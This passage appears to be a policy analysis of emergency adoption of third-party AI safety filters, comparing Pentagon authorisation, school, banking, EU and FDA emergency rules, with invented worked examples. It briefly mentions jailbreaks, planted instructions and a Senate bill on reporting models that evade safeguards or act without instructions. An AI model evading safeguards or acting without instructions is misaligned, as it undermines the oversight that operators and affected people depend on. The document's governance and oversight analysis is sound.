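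### Dividing control in the contract

Most deployers can divide control more easily than the Pentagon and its suppliers can. The flood agency answers to residents for what its assistant does, so it should set the filter's threshold, approve policy changes and be able to switch the filter off. The supplier knows how its classifier works, so it should be free to recommend a different threshold, fix security faults and refuse to let the agency advertise more protection than the tests support. The agency will probably have to accept the model developer's safeguards against severe misuse as they are, but it should ask which of its legitimate requests they might block.

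Both sides should also agree on exceptions in advance. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had expected officials to call it in real time for permission to go beyond a restriction. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any wider role in operational decisions, but relying on a phone call is a poor safeguard in an emergency. The flood agency could let its duty manager release a blocked reply immediately, record the reason and tell the supplier the next morning. A resident whose oxygen machine is about to lose power would then get an answer without waiting for the supplier.

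## Fast-track approval in defence

By Friday evening the flood agency has its test results and a contract, so an official there can decide whether to switch the filter on. A US military unit would also need an authority to operate, which is a named official's formal decision to accept a system's security risk and let it run on a military network.

Suppose, in another invented example, that a US Army engineer battalion is helping with flood relief and runs its own AI assistant on an Army network. The assistant sends 1,000 replies a day, and about one of them is dangerous. On Monday it tells a soldier to run a generator inside a closed tent. The soldier ignores the advice and reports it, and the battalion's commander wants an outside supplier's filter in place by Friday.

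### From mission sponsor to authority to operate

A supplier first needs someone in the military who wants its product. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, told a conference on 22 September 2026 that companies should find a functional owner, such as a program office or an operational unit, and shouldn't expect his office to find customers for them. MeriTalk reports that Chiulli's teams can help move the product towards authorisation once the supplier has found one. After an incident, this first step may take only an afternoon because the battalion is already asking for the filter.

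Security assessors then examine the filter's code, the systems it connects to and who could read its records. They have good reason to be careful, because the filter reads everything the assistant writes, and someone who took control of it could collect the battalion's messages or block the most important ones.

Testers, meanwhile, have to find out whether the filter works. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer, describes a Pentagon testing manual that requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. The battalion therefore couldn't rely on the supplier's examples and would need its own examples of dangerous and harmless replies, as the flood agency did. Testers can present their results in an "assurance case", which is much like a safety case.

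An authorising official weighs the evidence and decides whether to approve the software. Courtney estimates that authorisation routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. This estimate is for software on military networks in general, and a small filter might be approved faster. In the Army, approval for the office network doesn't automatically cover devices in the field, so the battalion might get a filter approved for its headquarters and then need a separate assessment for the tablets its soldiers carry along the river.

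In the meantime, the assistant keeps its existing approval. Over 90 days it would give about 90 dangerous replies, and a filter with a 15% miss rate would have stopped about 76 of them. A slow process meant to keep unsafe software off the network can therefore leave an unsafe assistant running without the filter. The commander can avoid this by turning off advice, which adds no new software to assess.

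### Who can shorten the process

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January, requires officials to remove "blockers" in areas including authorities to operate, testing, contracting and hiring. It also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board under the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. The board can waive requirements that come from department policy rather than law, and can refer other obstacles to more senior officials for immediate resolution.

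The following table applies these powers to the battalion's filter. The conditions are suggestions.

| Step | Who can shorten it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a sponsor | The battalion's commander | The commander writes down what the filter is for |
| Gathering security evidence | The supplier, with the Army's automated tools | The supplier lets those tools scan its code |
| Assessing security | An Army official who accepts another service's assessment | The version and the network closely match those in the earlier assessment |
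| Testing performance | The Barrier Removal Board, if the requirement is non-statutory | The battalion still tests the incident and its close variants |
| Accepting the risk | The authorising official, by deciding sooner | The approval covers one use and has an expiry date |

The board can't waive an act of Congress. The annual defence act that became law in December 2025 orders the Pentagon to write a security policy for AI, covering threats such as jailbreaks, planted instructions and attacks through suppliers. It also orders a new team to develop performance standards and testing procedures for AI models. It is less clear whether the board could waive a particular test that the Pentagon had written to comply with the act, since Congress required the procedures but left much of their content to the Pentagon.

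A board that meets monthly is also slow to respond to an incident. A request from the battalion arriving on a random day would wait about two weeks on average for the next meeting, and the assistant would give about 15 dangerous replies in that time. The power to refer obstacles upwards could shorten the wait, but only if a senior official takes an interest. The strategy's public text has no separate procedure for adding an outside filter after an incident, so the battalion would have to use these general powers.

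Courtney criticises the board for dealing with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. He would prefer a standing process for one service to accept a system that another has approved. A command can do something similar on a small scale by having one filter assessed before an incident and leaving it switched off. If an incident then occurs, staff would only have to write the policy and test it.

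The strategy also requires programme managers to make their systems modular and to document the connections well enough for a third party to add components without the main contractor's help. This should make the battalion's filter easier to connect. But the Pentagon must also use models free from usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight expects the resulting contract terms to conflict with common commercial safety guardrails.

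A filter that the battalion chooses, adjusts and can switch off is quite different from a restriction that a supplier imposes. But an official who disliked the filter could object that its false blocks also limit lawful uses. The battalion's request should therefore state who controls the filter's policy and how many legitimate questions it blocked in testing.

### Reusing an existing approval

The strategy also calls for rapid "reciprocity", in which one organisation accepts an authority to operate that another has granted. For example, if the Air Force had already approved version 2.1 of the filter, an Army official could reuse the Air Force's code scans, list of known weaknesses and record of what the filter connects to. Most of that evidence should still apply if the Army installs the same version on a similar network.

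The Air Force's performance results are much less useful. If its testers used questions about aircraft maintenance, they learned little about how often the filter misses advice on generators and floodwater. Courtney accepts that different uses need different assurance cases, but he objects that each service sets its own standards of evidence even for similar uses, such as how many items a test needs and which attacks it should include. If the Air Force had approved an AI system that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would not even have to read the Air Force's case.

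The battalion could therefore reuse the security assessment and spend three days doing its own testing for misses and false blocks. This might save months while keeping the test that matters most to its soldiers.

New Zealand's defence force also relied on existing controls, although it was adding a chatbot, not a filter. RNZ, the country's public broadcaster, reported that the force put the free version of Microsoft's Copilot on phones, tablets and laptops in September 2025. According to an internal Q&A, the force could move so fast only because Copilot inherited the controls of M365, Microsoft's office software. Staff could use Copilot with restricted documents but not secret ones, and they couldn't use any other generative AI.

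Those controls kept information inside the organisation but couldn't be used to check whether Copilot's answers were correct. A risk assessment in May 2025 had rated the tool as low to moderate risk and recommended clearer rules and ownership as soon as possible. A year later, the force was still drafting its directive on acceptable use and had no date for issuing it.

The battalion's quickest option may likewise be a filter from the cloud company that already hosts its assistant. If an official approves the filter before the rules for using it are ready, the approval should lapse on a set date unless the rules are finished by then. Otherwise, the battalion could end up using the filter for a year without finished rules.

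### When a new model arrives within 30 days

The January strategy directs officials to have suppliers' latest models available within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. A model update can invalidate a filter's test results, so faster updates mean the filter has to be tested more often.

How much staff need to retest after a model change depends on what the filter checks. A filter that checks only soldiers' questions receives the same text whichever model answers them, so a new model doesn't directly change its miss rate. A filter that checks replies needs a new test. A filter that reads a model's internal activity may need complete retraining, or may not run on the new model at all.

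Suppose the battalion's supplier releases a new model every two months, and the filter's approval takes three months and covers only the model tested. If testing starts on day 0, the next model comes out on day 60 and reaches the battalion by day 90, when the official signs the approval for the old one. The battalion would then never have a valid approval for the model it was using.

A short retest solves most of this problem. With six releases a year and three working days per test, one team would spend 18 working days a year testing the battalion's filter. But the workload rises quickly if staff can choose among models. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that in May the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate models. If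 one command used a model from each supplier and each model had six releases a year, its team would need to run 48 tests a year, which would take 144 working days.

Testers should run the assistant and filter together, because a change in the model can matter more than a change in the miss rate. Suppose the old model gives 30 dangerous replies a month and the filter misses 15% of them, so between four and five reach soldiers. The new model gives only 15, but their wording raises the miss rate to 40%, so six get through. The new model is safer by itself but slightly more dangerous with this filter. If it gave only 10, four would get through, a small improvement despite the higher miss rate.

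Three days of testing fit easily into a 30-day window, as long as testers get the model when the supplier releases it. If the filter fails on day 29, the battalion can miss the deadline, field the new model with a filter that doesn't work, or field it with advice turned off. An official should choose between these options before the first update, when nobody is waiting for the new model yet. Turning advice off is probably best for the battalion, since soldiers could still use the new model for routine tasks that carry less risk.

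### Project Gatekeeper

The Army is trying to shorten the security assessment through a pilot called Project Gatekeeper. According to MeriTalk, suppliers connect their software to automated tools that the Army manages, and use their own access to commercial AI models to analyse their code. The tools scan the code, check it against security rules, produce documents for the authorisation package and help the Army see which components a product contains. Suppliers sign in through a government website and do not need a military identity card.

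Gatekeeper gets the evidence to the authorising official sooner, but the official still decides whether to accept the risk. This division of work makes sense because software can consistently do much of the tedious work of checking thousands of lines of code against a list. Deciding whether a battalion should accept the remaining risk during a flood requires knowledge of the mission and someone who will answer for the result.

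The pilot would support only part of a filter supplier's case. A code scan can find an outdated component or an unexpected network connection, but it can't measure how often the filter misses dangerous advice, because that depends on the filter's training and the policy it applies. A filter could pass every scan and still let all the generator replies through. Officials who approve a product because of a clean Gatekeeper report may know almost nothing about whether it works, even if they know a great deal about its security.

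If the AI model that analyses the code tends to overlook one kind of flaw, it may overlook that flaw in every product it checks, and officials will see a series of reassuring reports. The Army could guard against this by having people examine a random sample of products in full. If they checked 30 products and found no serious flaw that Gatekeeper had missed, up to about 10% of all products could still have one.

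### Whether delay is the greater risk

Hegseth argues that slow approval endangers soldiers. In a January speech reported by Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that barriers to authorisation, testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks". The strategy goes further, instructing officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". This argument is stronger for a safety filter than for most software, because each day of delay leaves the assistant without that protection.

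A calculation with invented figures shows when the argument holds. Suppose a dangerous reply costs the battalion $10,000 on average, counting the many that soldiers ignore and the few they might follow. If there is one dangerous reply a day, a filter that misses 15% of them prevents an average of $8,500 of harm a day. Its false blocks cost $1,000 a day, so switching it on 90 days early gains $675,000. But there is a 2% chance that the filter has a security flaw the full assessment would have found.

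| | Filter connected to the wider network | Filter on an isolated machine |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from acting 90 days early | $675,000 | $675,000 |
| Cost if the flaw exists | $50 million | $5 million |
| Expected cost of the flaw | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Result of acting early | $325,000 loss | $575,000 gain |

The battalion should wait for the assessment if the filter is connected to the wider network, but installing it before the assessment is finished is worthwhile if engineers isolate it so that it can send data only to the assistant. An official can therefore sometimes approve a filter sooner by limiting what it could damage. As with the flood agency, turning off the assistant's advice might be better than either waiting or installing the filter early.

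*Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a George Washington University law article, argues that the strategy wrongly treats oversight and speed as a straight trade-off. It says that authorisation and testing used to be the default for every system, and that the power to waive them makes oversight an exception officials can negotiate. It also warns that the Pentagon is losing experienced buying staff through retirements, buyouts and job cuts. The remaining staff will have fewer colleagues to help them judge when a waiver is safe, even as they gain more discretion to waive rules.

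Defenders of the strategy could reply that a rule with no exceptions can also cause harm, for example by leaving the battalion's assistant unfiltered for three months. Waivers don't have to weaken oversight if someone keeps track of them. If the board postpones a test for 30 days, names the person who must complete it and cancels the approval if they don't, the battalion still has to produce the evidence. A waiver with no end date or named person would support the article's criticism. The strategy requires monthly reports on how fast its main projects move, but it doesn't require similar reports on which tests officials have waived.

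Kane and Chaudhry agree with Hegseth that the Pentagon had to remove many of the old barriers. They think it now needs people, policies and equipment for evaluation, and that squeezing evaluation into 30 days could defeat the purpose of moving fast. Soldiers learn not to trust a model when nobody has worked out how it fails, and they find ways round systems they don't trust. Likewise, if a filter blocks sensible questions about generators in its first week, soldiers may ask a chatbot on their own phones instead, where the battalion has no filter.

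The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's main projects, according to Kane and Chaudhry. This suggests that removing rules doesn't guarantee speed, although a project can miss a deadline for many reasons. They also criticise a June 2026 presidential memorandum, which calls for reliable and controllable AI but doesn't assign that work to an office or fund it.

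Approving AI for specific uses, as the former intelligence-agency AI chief recommends in The Cipher Brief, could reduce the conflict. He would use general-purpose models only to coordinate narrower tools, each tested for its own function. He cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as a model because it requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic operational tests. The directive wouldn't cover the battalion's assistant, which isn't a weapon, but the idea of testing for one function still applies.

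Narrowing the use can also make testing faster. The flood agency needed dangerous replies about 40 hazards because residents ask about almost anything. If the battalion limits its assistant to questions about its own equipment, it might need to cover only 10 hazards, with a quarter as many dangerous replies. But each new use needs another test. A commander who later wants medical advice from the assistant would have to seek approval again, and under pressure might be tempted to assume the first approval covers it.

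### Ten projects that GAO examined

Fast approval often relies on monitoring to catch what the shortened tests missed. A report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, gives some reason to doubt that this monitoring will happen. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) examines how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI, including six "tenets" from 2021 covering areas such as oversight, testing and real-time monitoring.

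GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. Officials for four of the projects said the requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the other seven expected monitoring, and nine of the ten parts had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so.

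Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems operationally. Finding risks is part of careful preparation, though KJZZ mentions it among the concerns. The four teams that hadn't identified any may deserve more attention, since it is hard to believe that a military AI system has none.

GAO cautions that its survey can't show how common these problems are across the Pentagon. Officials had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026 and believed the real number was higher. GAO asked selected components about ten selected projects. Even with a random sample, a result of four in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know how monitoring will work.

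Officials answered between June and August 2025, about five months before the January strategy. Their answers show that some projects had gaps before the new pressure for speed, but not whether the strategy made oversight better or worse. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in the KJZZ story that the tenets came from a memorandum and weren't a formal department instruction, so an official in a hurry could treat them as optional without breaking a rule.

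GAO's findings about staffing support the concern about capacity raised in the law article. By February 2026, the Pentagon had filled only three of the ten authorised posts in its Responsible AI Division, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said they had problems during that time that collaboration could have eased.

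Two other survey answers are more relevant to outside filters, although they come from a post on an anonymous website, Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Marine Corps reportedly said that tools for responsible AI weren't available on its classified systems, and the Air Force reportedly said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency. If these answers are typical, a unit on a classified network may have trouble testing a filter and finding out why it blocked something.

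The Pentagon agreed to give the council a formal charter and address its staffing needs, but GAO told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October. The battalion shouldn't count on a central office to watch its filter, so the filter's approval should make someone in the battalion responsible for reading what it blocks each day. The approval might end if the filter blocks more than 10 legitimate questions in a day or misses any variant of the generator advice.

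### A Senate bill on reporting by AI contractors

Congress may require more information from suppliers after approval. Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons had called for investigations after the near-miss over the Chinese ship. On 21 September, they wrote to the Pentagon that they were worried it was putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance.

A separate proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon about their security practices, unauthorised access to their models, and cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. Contractors would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovering it. For serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour, they would have seven days from discovering that the problem was material. *Bipartisan Senate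 bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the proposal as it stood on 8 October.

The second deadline could allow a long delay, because a company might spend weeks deciding whether a problem is material. The bill would also require companies to certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate. If a supplier released a new model every month and the Pentagon fielded each one within 30 days, up to three models could arrive between certifications.

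These duties would probably not apply to most suppliers of emergency filters, because the bill covers companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. The battalion's 90-day contract might cost a few thousand dollars. If a small supplier learned that attackers had defeated its filter, the bill would not require it to tell the battalion. The battalion should put its own reporting deadline in the contract. For a filter that checks safety advice during a flood, 24 hours would be more suitable than seven days.

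## Emergency adoption in consumer services, schools, health and finance

The Army battalion needs an official's signature before it can install a filter. A civilian organisation may be able to switch one on without approval, or it may need a regulator's permission first. The table compares how four sectors handle a safeguard they need before it is fully proven. Their rules were not written for AI filters bought after an incident, though the rules for schools come close.

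| Sector | Who approves the safeguard | Minimum evidence | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer services in the UK | The company | A risk assessment of the service | The company |
| Schools in England | The supplier vouches for the product and the school chooses it | "Sufficient" testing with realistic users, repeated for each new version | The supplier or the school |
| Large banks in the UK and US | The bank's own managers | Independent validation or, in urgent cases, known limits and extra controls | The bank |
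| Medical products in a US emergency | The Food and Drug Administration | Reason to believe that the product may work and that its benefits outweigh its risks | The Food and Drug Administration |

### Regulatory pressure over Grok

In late December 2025, people used Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The figures give an idea of the scale, but not of how many images were illegal.

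Regulators acted within days. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it a chance to explain how people had shared such images so widely (Ofcom, 2026). By 7 January the data protection regulator had also contacted X and xAI, which develops Grok. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act to protect people in the UK from illegal content. According to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, X could be fined £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. California soon began a similar inquiry.

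By 15 January, ten days after Ofcom's first contact, X had announced that it had stopped the tool from putting real people into revealing clothing. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, describes reports that the change covered Grok's public posts but not the separate Grok Assistant on X, and depended partly on the user's location. Other reports suggested that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear that morning. These reports came within hours of the announcement, so they are weak evidence of how well the restrictions worked later.

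None of these accounts mentions a third-party filter, and X appears to have changed its own tool. The case is therefore evidence of how fast regulatory pressure can build, not of how well third-party filters work.

The reported gap between public posts and the assistant could make any filter less effective. Suppose people send 1,000 requests for abusive images a day, 600 through public posts and 400 through a private assistant. A filter that catches 90% of the public requests stops 540. If half of those requests then succeed through the assistant, the filter prevents only 270 images, or 27% of the total.

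Ofcom called X's quick fix "a welcome development" but continued to investigate what had gone wrong. Long after a filter is running, a regulator may therefore want the original logs and a record of each change.

On 3 February Ofcom also set out the limits of its powers over chatbots. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product standards for schools, explains that the Act covers AI services that let users share content with each other or that search live websites. The Act might therefore cover an image posted on X, but not the same image if a stand-alone chatbot shows it to one user.

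### Standards for AI products in schools

Those product standards, last updated on 19 January 2026, apply to England and are mainly for suppliers. SWGfL, an online safety charity, notes that the January 2025 version was non-statutory. Schools can still use the standards to decide what to buy. An organisation adding a filter under pressure can use them as a checklist.

Suppose a homework app's maths tutor tells a 13-year-old how to skip meals without her parents noticing. The app's maker wants to add an outside supplier's filter over the weekend. The Department for Education expects filtering to be built into the product, so that a school buys a complete system. Its testing standard also covers "a separate safety layer". If a company further up the supply chain provides the safeguard, the supplier that deals with the school is responsible for ensuring it meets the standards.

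Under the standards, the product should prevent pupils "effectively and reliably" from generating or seeing harmful content, throughout a conversation and on any device, including a pupil's own phone. The standards do not specify an acceptable miss rate. The filter should handle images, several languages, common misspellings and abbreviations, and it should adjust to the pupil's age and any special educational needs. A filter that works only on correctly spelled English, one message at a time, would not meet the standards even if it blocked the advice about skipping meals.

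A filter that only blocks messages could also hide signs that a child is in trouble. If the pupil types "I haven't eaten since Tuesday" and the filter silently discards the message, no adult learns about it. The standards expect the product to record prompts and responses, alert staff to messages that suggest a safeguarding problem, and point the pupil towards support. When it blocks something, it should explain why in language suited to the child's age. It should also collect and confirm the contact details of the school's safeguarding lead before activation, so an app that never collected them needs to add this step as well as a filter.

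Alerts could become ineffective if there are too many. If pupils at one school send the tutor 5,000 messages a day, a false-block rate of 0.5% would mean about 25 false alerts a day for the safeguarding lead to read. Under the standards, reports should not overburden staff, but the supplier and the school decide how many alerts are too many.

Blocking too much can also harm teaching. *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings 2026* (2026) repeats a warning that "over blocking" shouldn't unreasonably restrict what schools can teach about online safety. It cites a 2010 finding by Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, that pupils with "managed" internet access understood how to stay safe better than pupils with "locked down" access. This finding predates AI tutors, and schools that trusted pupils with more access may also have taught online safety better. Still, biology classes need to ask about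 eating disorders, and a hastily chosen filter might well block those questions.

The department has separate standards for schools' own filtering systems. Smoothwall's *The 2026 DfE Filtering and Monitoring Standards* quotes a new paragraph telling all schools to consider whether they need a system that can handle AI-generated content. Smoothwall sells such systems but acknowledges that the paragraph doesn't require any particular type.

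The product standards on filtering, security and testing make no exception for emergencies. Under these standards, suppliers should test new versions sufficiently before release, with a realistic range of users. The app's maker should therefore test the filter during the week before adding it. Pupils can do their maths homework without the tutor for a few days, so the maker should turn it off over the weekend, or at least restrict it to maths.

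### How banks validate models they buy

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets out revised guidance that three US bank regulators issued on 17 April 2026. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but an "urgent business need" may require them to use it sooner. Validation means checking whether the model works as expected and where it fails, and is preferably done by people who had no part in building it. A bank that uses a model before validation should look harder at the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and add controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

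The guidance also covers models from outside suppliers. A bank should understand how the model works, what data the supplier used to develop it and how well it performs, and then keep checking that it suits the bank's purposes. The regulators accept that a supplier may keep its code, data or methods secret, but the bank or an outside party should still validate the product.

The guidance is less clear about which AI filters it covers. It excludes simple rule-based software, so a list of banned words would fall outside it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which probably rules out a language model that reads a written policy. A traditional classifier that scores each reply is more likely to be covered. Under the guidance, banks are still expected to choose suitable controls for excluded tools, but it isn't enforceable in itself and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion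 in assets.

The UK rules have a wider scope. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) covers models with non-numerical outputs, and the Bank of England's *SS1/23* (2023) states that the principles apply "regardless of technology". The principles took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. In April 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) made some amendments, which it classed as low-impact.

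A UK bank that buys a model must make sure the model has been validated to the bank's own standards. The bank should also check that the supplier's data and assumptions are relevant, and measure the model's performance using the bank's own results.

For its most important models, a UK bank must decide in advance which exceptions it would allow, including using a model before it has been validated. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects any such use to be temporary and to have senior managers' support. The bank should also adjust the model's output to account for uncertainty. With a filter, that might mean sending every borderline reply to a member of staff. The bank's directors remain responsible, even if the supplier made the mistake.

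Suppose a bank's chatbot has 2,000 conversations about mortgages a day, and in 10 of them it wrongly tells a borrower that early repayment is free. Each mistake costs the bank £300, or £3,000 a day. An unvalidated filter might catch most of these replies or hardly any. But if early repayment comes up in only 200 of the conversations, the bank could send those to staff. At five minutes each, they would take about 17 hours of staff time a day, or £340 at £20 an hour. As long as the software can recognise the topic, the bank avoids nearly all the harm and can validate the filter on replies the chatbot drafts but doesn't send.

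### When a filter changes a high-risk system under EU law

A filter can also change who is legally responsible for a system. The EU AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including marking exams and scoring people's creditworthiness. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, security and human oversight.

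The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after the system goes on the market or into use that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A deployer that makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk, and the system needs a new assessment. These obligations apply once the Act's high-risk rules cover that type of system.

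Suppose an exam board adds an outside filter to its marking system after the system writes a cruel comment on a pupil's essay about self-harm. If the filter only stops comments from reaching pupils, without changing marks, it probably isn't a substantial modification. If it removes every essay that mentions self-harm before the marking model reads it, those pupils may get no mark. That affects the system's accuracy and could affect its fairness, so the filter probably is a substantial modification unless the provider had planned for it.

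A provider can prepare for an emergency by describing an optional filter in its original assessment, along with the range of thresholds it has tested. If an exam board later switches on the filter within that range, the change counts as planned. The definition has no exception for urgent changes, but for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health, national authorities can let a high-risk system operate for a limited time before its assessment is complete.

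### Emergency authorisation of medical products

US health law has a more developed version of this kind of temporary permission. The health secretary must first determine that an emergency exists and declare that it justifies emergency use authorisations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then authorise medical products that lack full approval, or new uses of approved ones, as the US health department's Office of Inspector General explains in *The Food and Drug Administration's Role in Facilitating Testing for COVID-19*.

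Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets four tests for an authorisation:

- The threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
- The available evidence makes it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective.
- The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
- No adequate, approved alternative is available.

The second test requires less evidence than full approval does. In exchange, the FDA requires that patients and health workers be told that the authorisation is only for emergency use and what the main risks are, and that someone monitor and report harmful effects. The FDA can also restrict who may supply or use the product. It can revoke the authorisation if the product no longer meets the tests or if public safety requires it, and the authorisation ends when the emergency declaration does.

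The flood agency's filter might pass an equivalent of the second test after an afternoon's work on a few dozen examples. It would have more trouble with the fourth, because the agency can turn off the assistant's advice instead. Before installing an unproven filter, a deployer that applied that fourth test to itself would have to explain why restricting the system wasn't enough.

### COVID-19 antibody tests in 2020

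In March 2020 the FDA let companies skip even this lighter review for antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection in the blood. These tests can help researchers estimate how many people have had a disease, but they can't establish whether someone is infected now.

The FDA had some reason to worry about delay. It had required developers of tests for active infection to seek emergency authorisation, and *Proposal for a national diagnostics action plan for the United States* argues that this at first slowed laboratories that had made their own tests. The FDA later let these laboratories notify it and then take 15 days to prepare an application.

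On 16 March the FDA allowed companies to sell antibody tests without authorisation if they validated the tests themselves and notified the agency. Test reports had to state that the FDA hadn't reviewed the test and that its results couldn't be used to diagnose or rule out infection. The FDA officials Shah and Shuren write in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that the agency meant to limit the tests to laboratories with specialist staff. It thought it could be more flexible because doctors wouldn't use these tests to diagnose current infections.

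Seven weeks later, companies had launched about 160 antibody tests in the US, and the FDA had authorised 12. *FDA to rein in flood of coronavirus blood tests after lax oversight* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports that some hospitals and local governments had bought tests that turned out to be inaccurate or fraudulent. Some companies falsely claimed that the FDA had approved their tests, or that people could use them at home or to diagnose an infection. *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021) also mentions tests based on falsified data. The label warnings and the restriction to specialist laboratories hadn't prevented these problems.

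On 4 May the FDA gave commercial manufacturers of antibody tests 10 business days to apply for authorisation and submit their data, and it planned to publicly name those that didn't. It also set minimum accuracy standards, which according to BioWorld required a test to correctly identify at least 90% of samples with antibodies and 95% of samples without them. For a filter, that would mean a miss rate of at most 10% and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

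Meanwhile, the National Cancer Institute, a government research body, began checking tests independently. It ran each one on the same kind of panel, made up of 30 blood samples with antibodies and 80 without. By 4 May it had sent the FDA results for 13 test kits. Shah and Shuren wrote that a "concerning number" of commercial tests were either promoted for the wrong uses or performing poorly in independent evaluation. They didn't give separate figures for the two problems.

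A panel with only 30 positive samples gives a rough estimate of a test's detection rate. A test that found 27 of them would just reach 90%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 98%.

Tests that passed review had better reported accuracy. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* lists 61 authorised tests, using FDA figures from November 2020. They correctly identified about 88% to 100% of positive samples and 95% to 100% of negative ones. By then the FDA had also revoked two authorisations. These results don't prove that review made the tests more accurate, because review also kept the worst ones off the list.

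Even a test that met both standards could mislead people where few had caught the virus. If 5% of a town's residents had been infected, such a test could give 45 correct positives and about 48 false ones for every 1,000 people tested. Someone with a false positive might believe they were immune and take more risks. Nobody yet knew how much protection antibodies gave.

The FDA changed its view of its March 2020 policy on antibody tests within a year. In May 2020, Jeff Shuren and his co-author defended the policy as suitable for its time, and argued that early tests had helped to generate useful information. In February 2021, Shuren and another FDA official, Timothy Stenzel, called it "flawed" and wrote that, with hindsight, they wouldn't have let companies sell antibody tests without review, even within the limits they had set (excerpted in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with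 COVID-19 Antibody Tests*, 2021). By then the FDA had removed 225 tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and placed 88 firms on an import alert.

Officials are fairly credible when they admit a mistake by their own agency. But these officials made their judgment after learning which tests were bad, and they didn't estimate the harm that a delay of several weeks would have done. The health department's inspector general reached a more mixed conclusion in 2022, finding that the FDA had made "calculated decisions" to make more tests available, sometimes accepting lower accuracy or a lack of proper evidence, according to MedTech Dive.

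### How far the comparison with AI filters holds

Antibody tests and AI filters are both classifiers, so both miss some cases and raise false alarms. Suppliers of either can choose favourable test material, and buyers can use either beyond its intended purpose. People tried to diagnose patients with an antibody test meant to measure past infections across a city. A minister could just as easily claim that an assistant is safe because it has a filter bought to stop advice about generators.

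The antibody case also supports moving quickly when buyers can check products themselves, since early access did less harm when buyers could tell good tests from bad ones. According to Shah and Shuren, some specialist laboratories ran their own checks on commercial tests and used only those that were good enough. However, *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* warns that even specialist laboratories vary greatly in size and capacity. An AI deployer without its own staff to test filters has more reason to wait for someone else's results.

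Shuren and Stenzel recommend setting up independent evaluation before the next outbreak. A government could do the same for filters by keeping a bank of dangerous and harmless replies and using it to test any product within a day. It would have to keep the replies secret and regularly add new ones. The results would carry over to new settings less well than those of blood tests, because patients' blood usually differs little between cities, while a filter's accuracy on flood advice is a poor guide to its accuracy on mortgages.

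People who want to defeat a filter can change their wording overnight, a problem that antibody tests don't have. Harm is also harder to label than past infection, because a laboratory can confirm an infection with a different kind of test, but sensible people may disagree about whether a reply is dangerous. A filter's accuracy can therefore fall quickly after it passes an independent test, so an emergency approval for one should probably expire in weeks.

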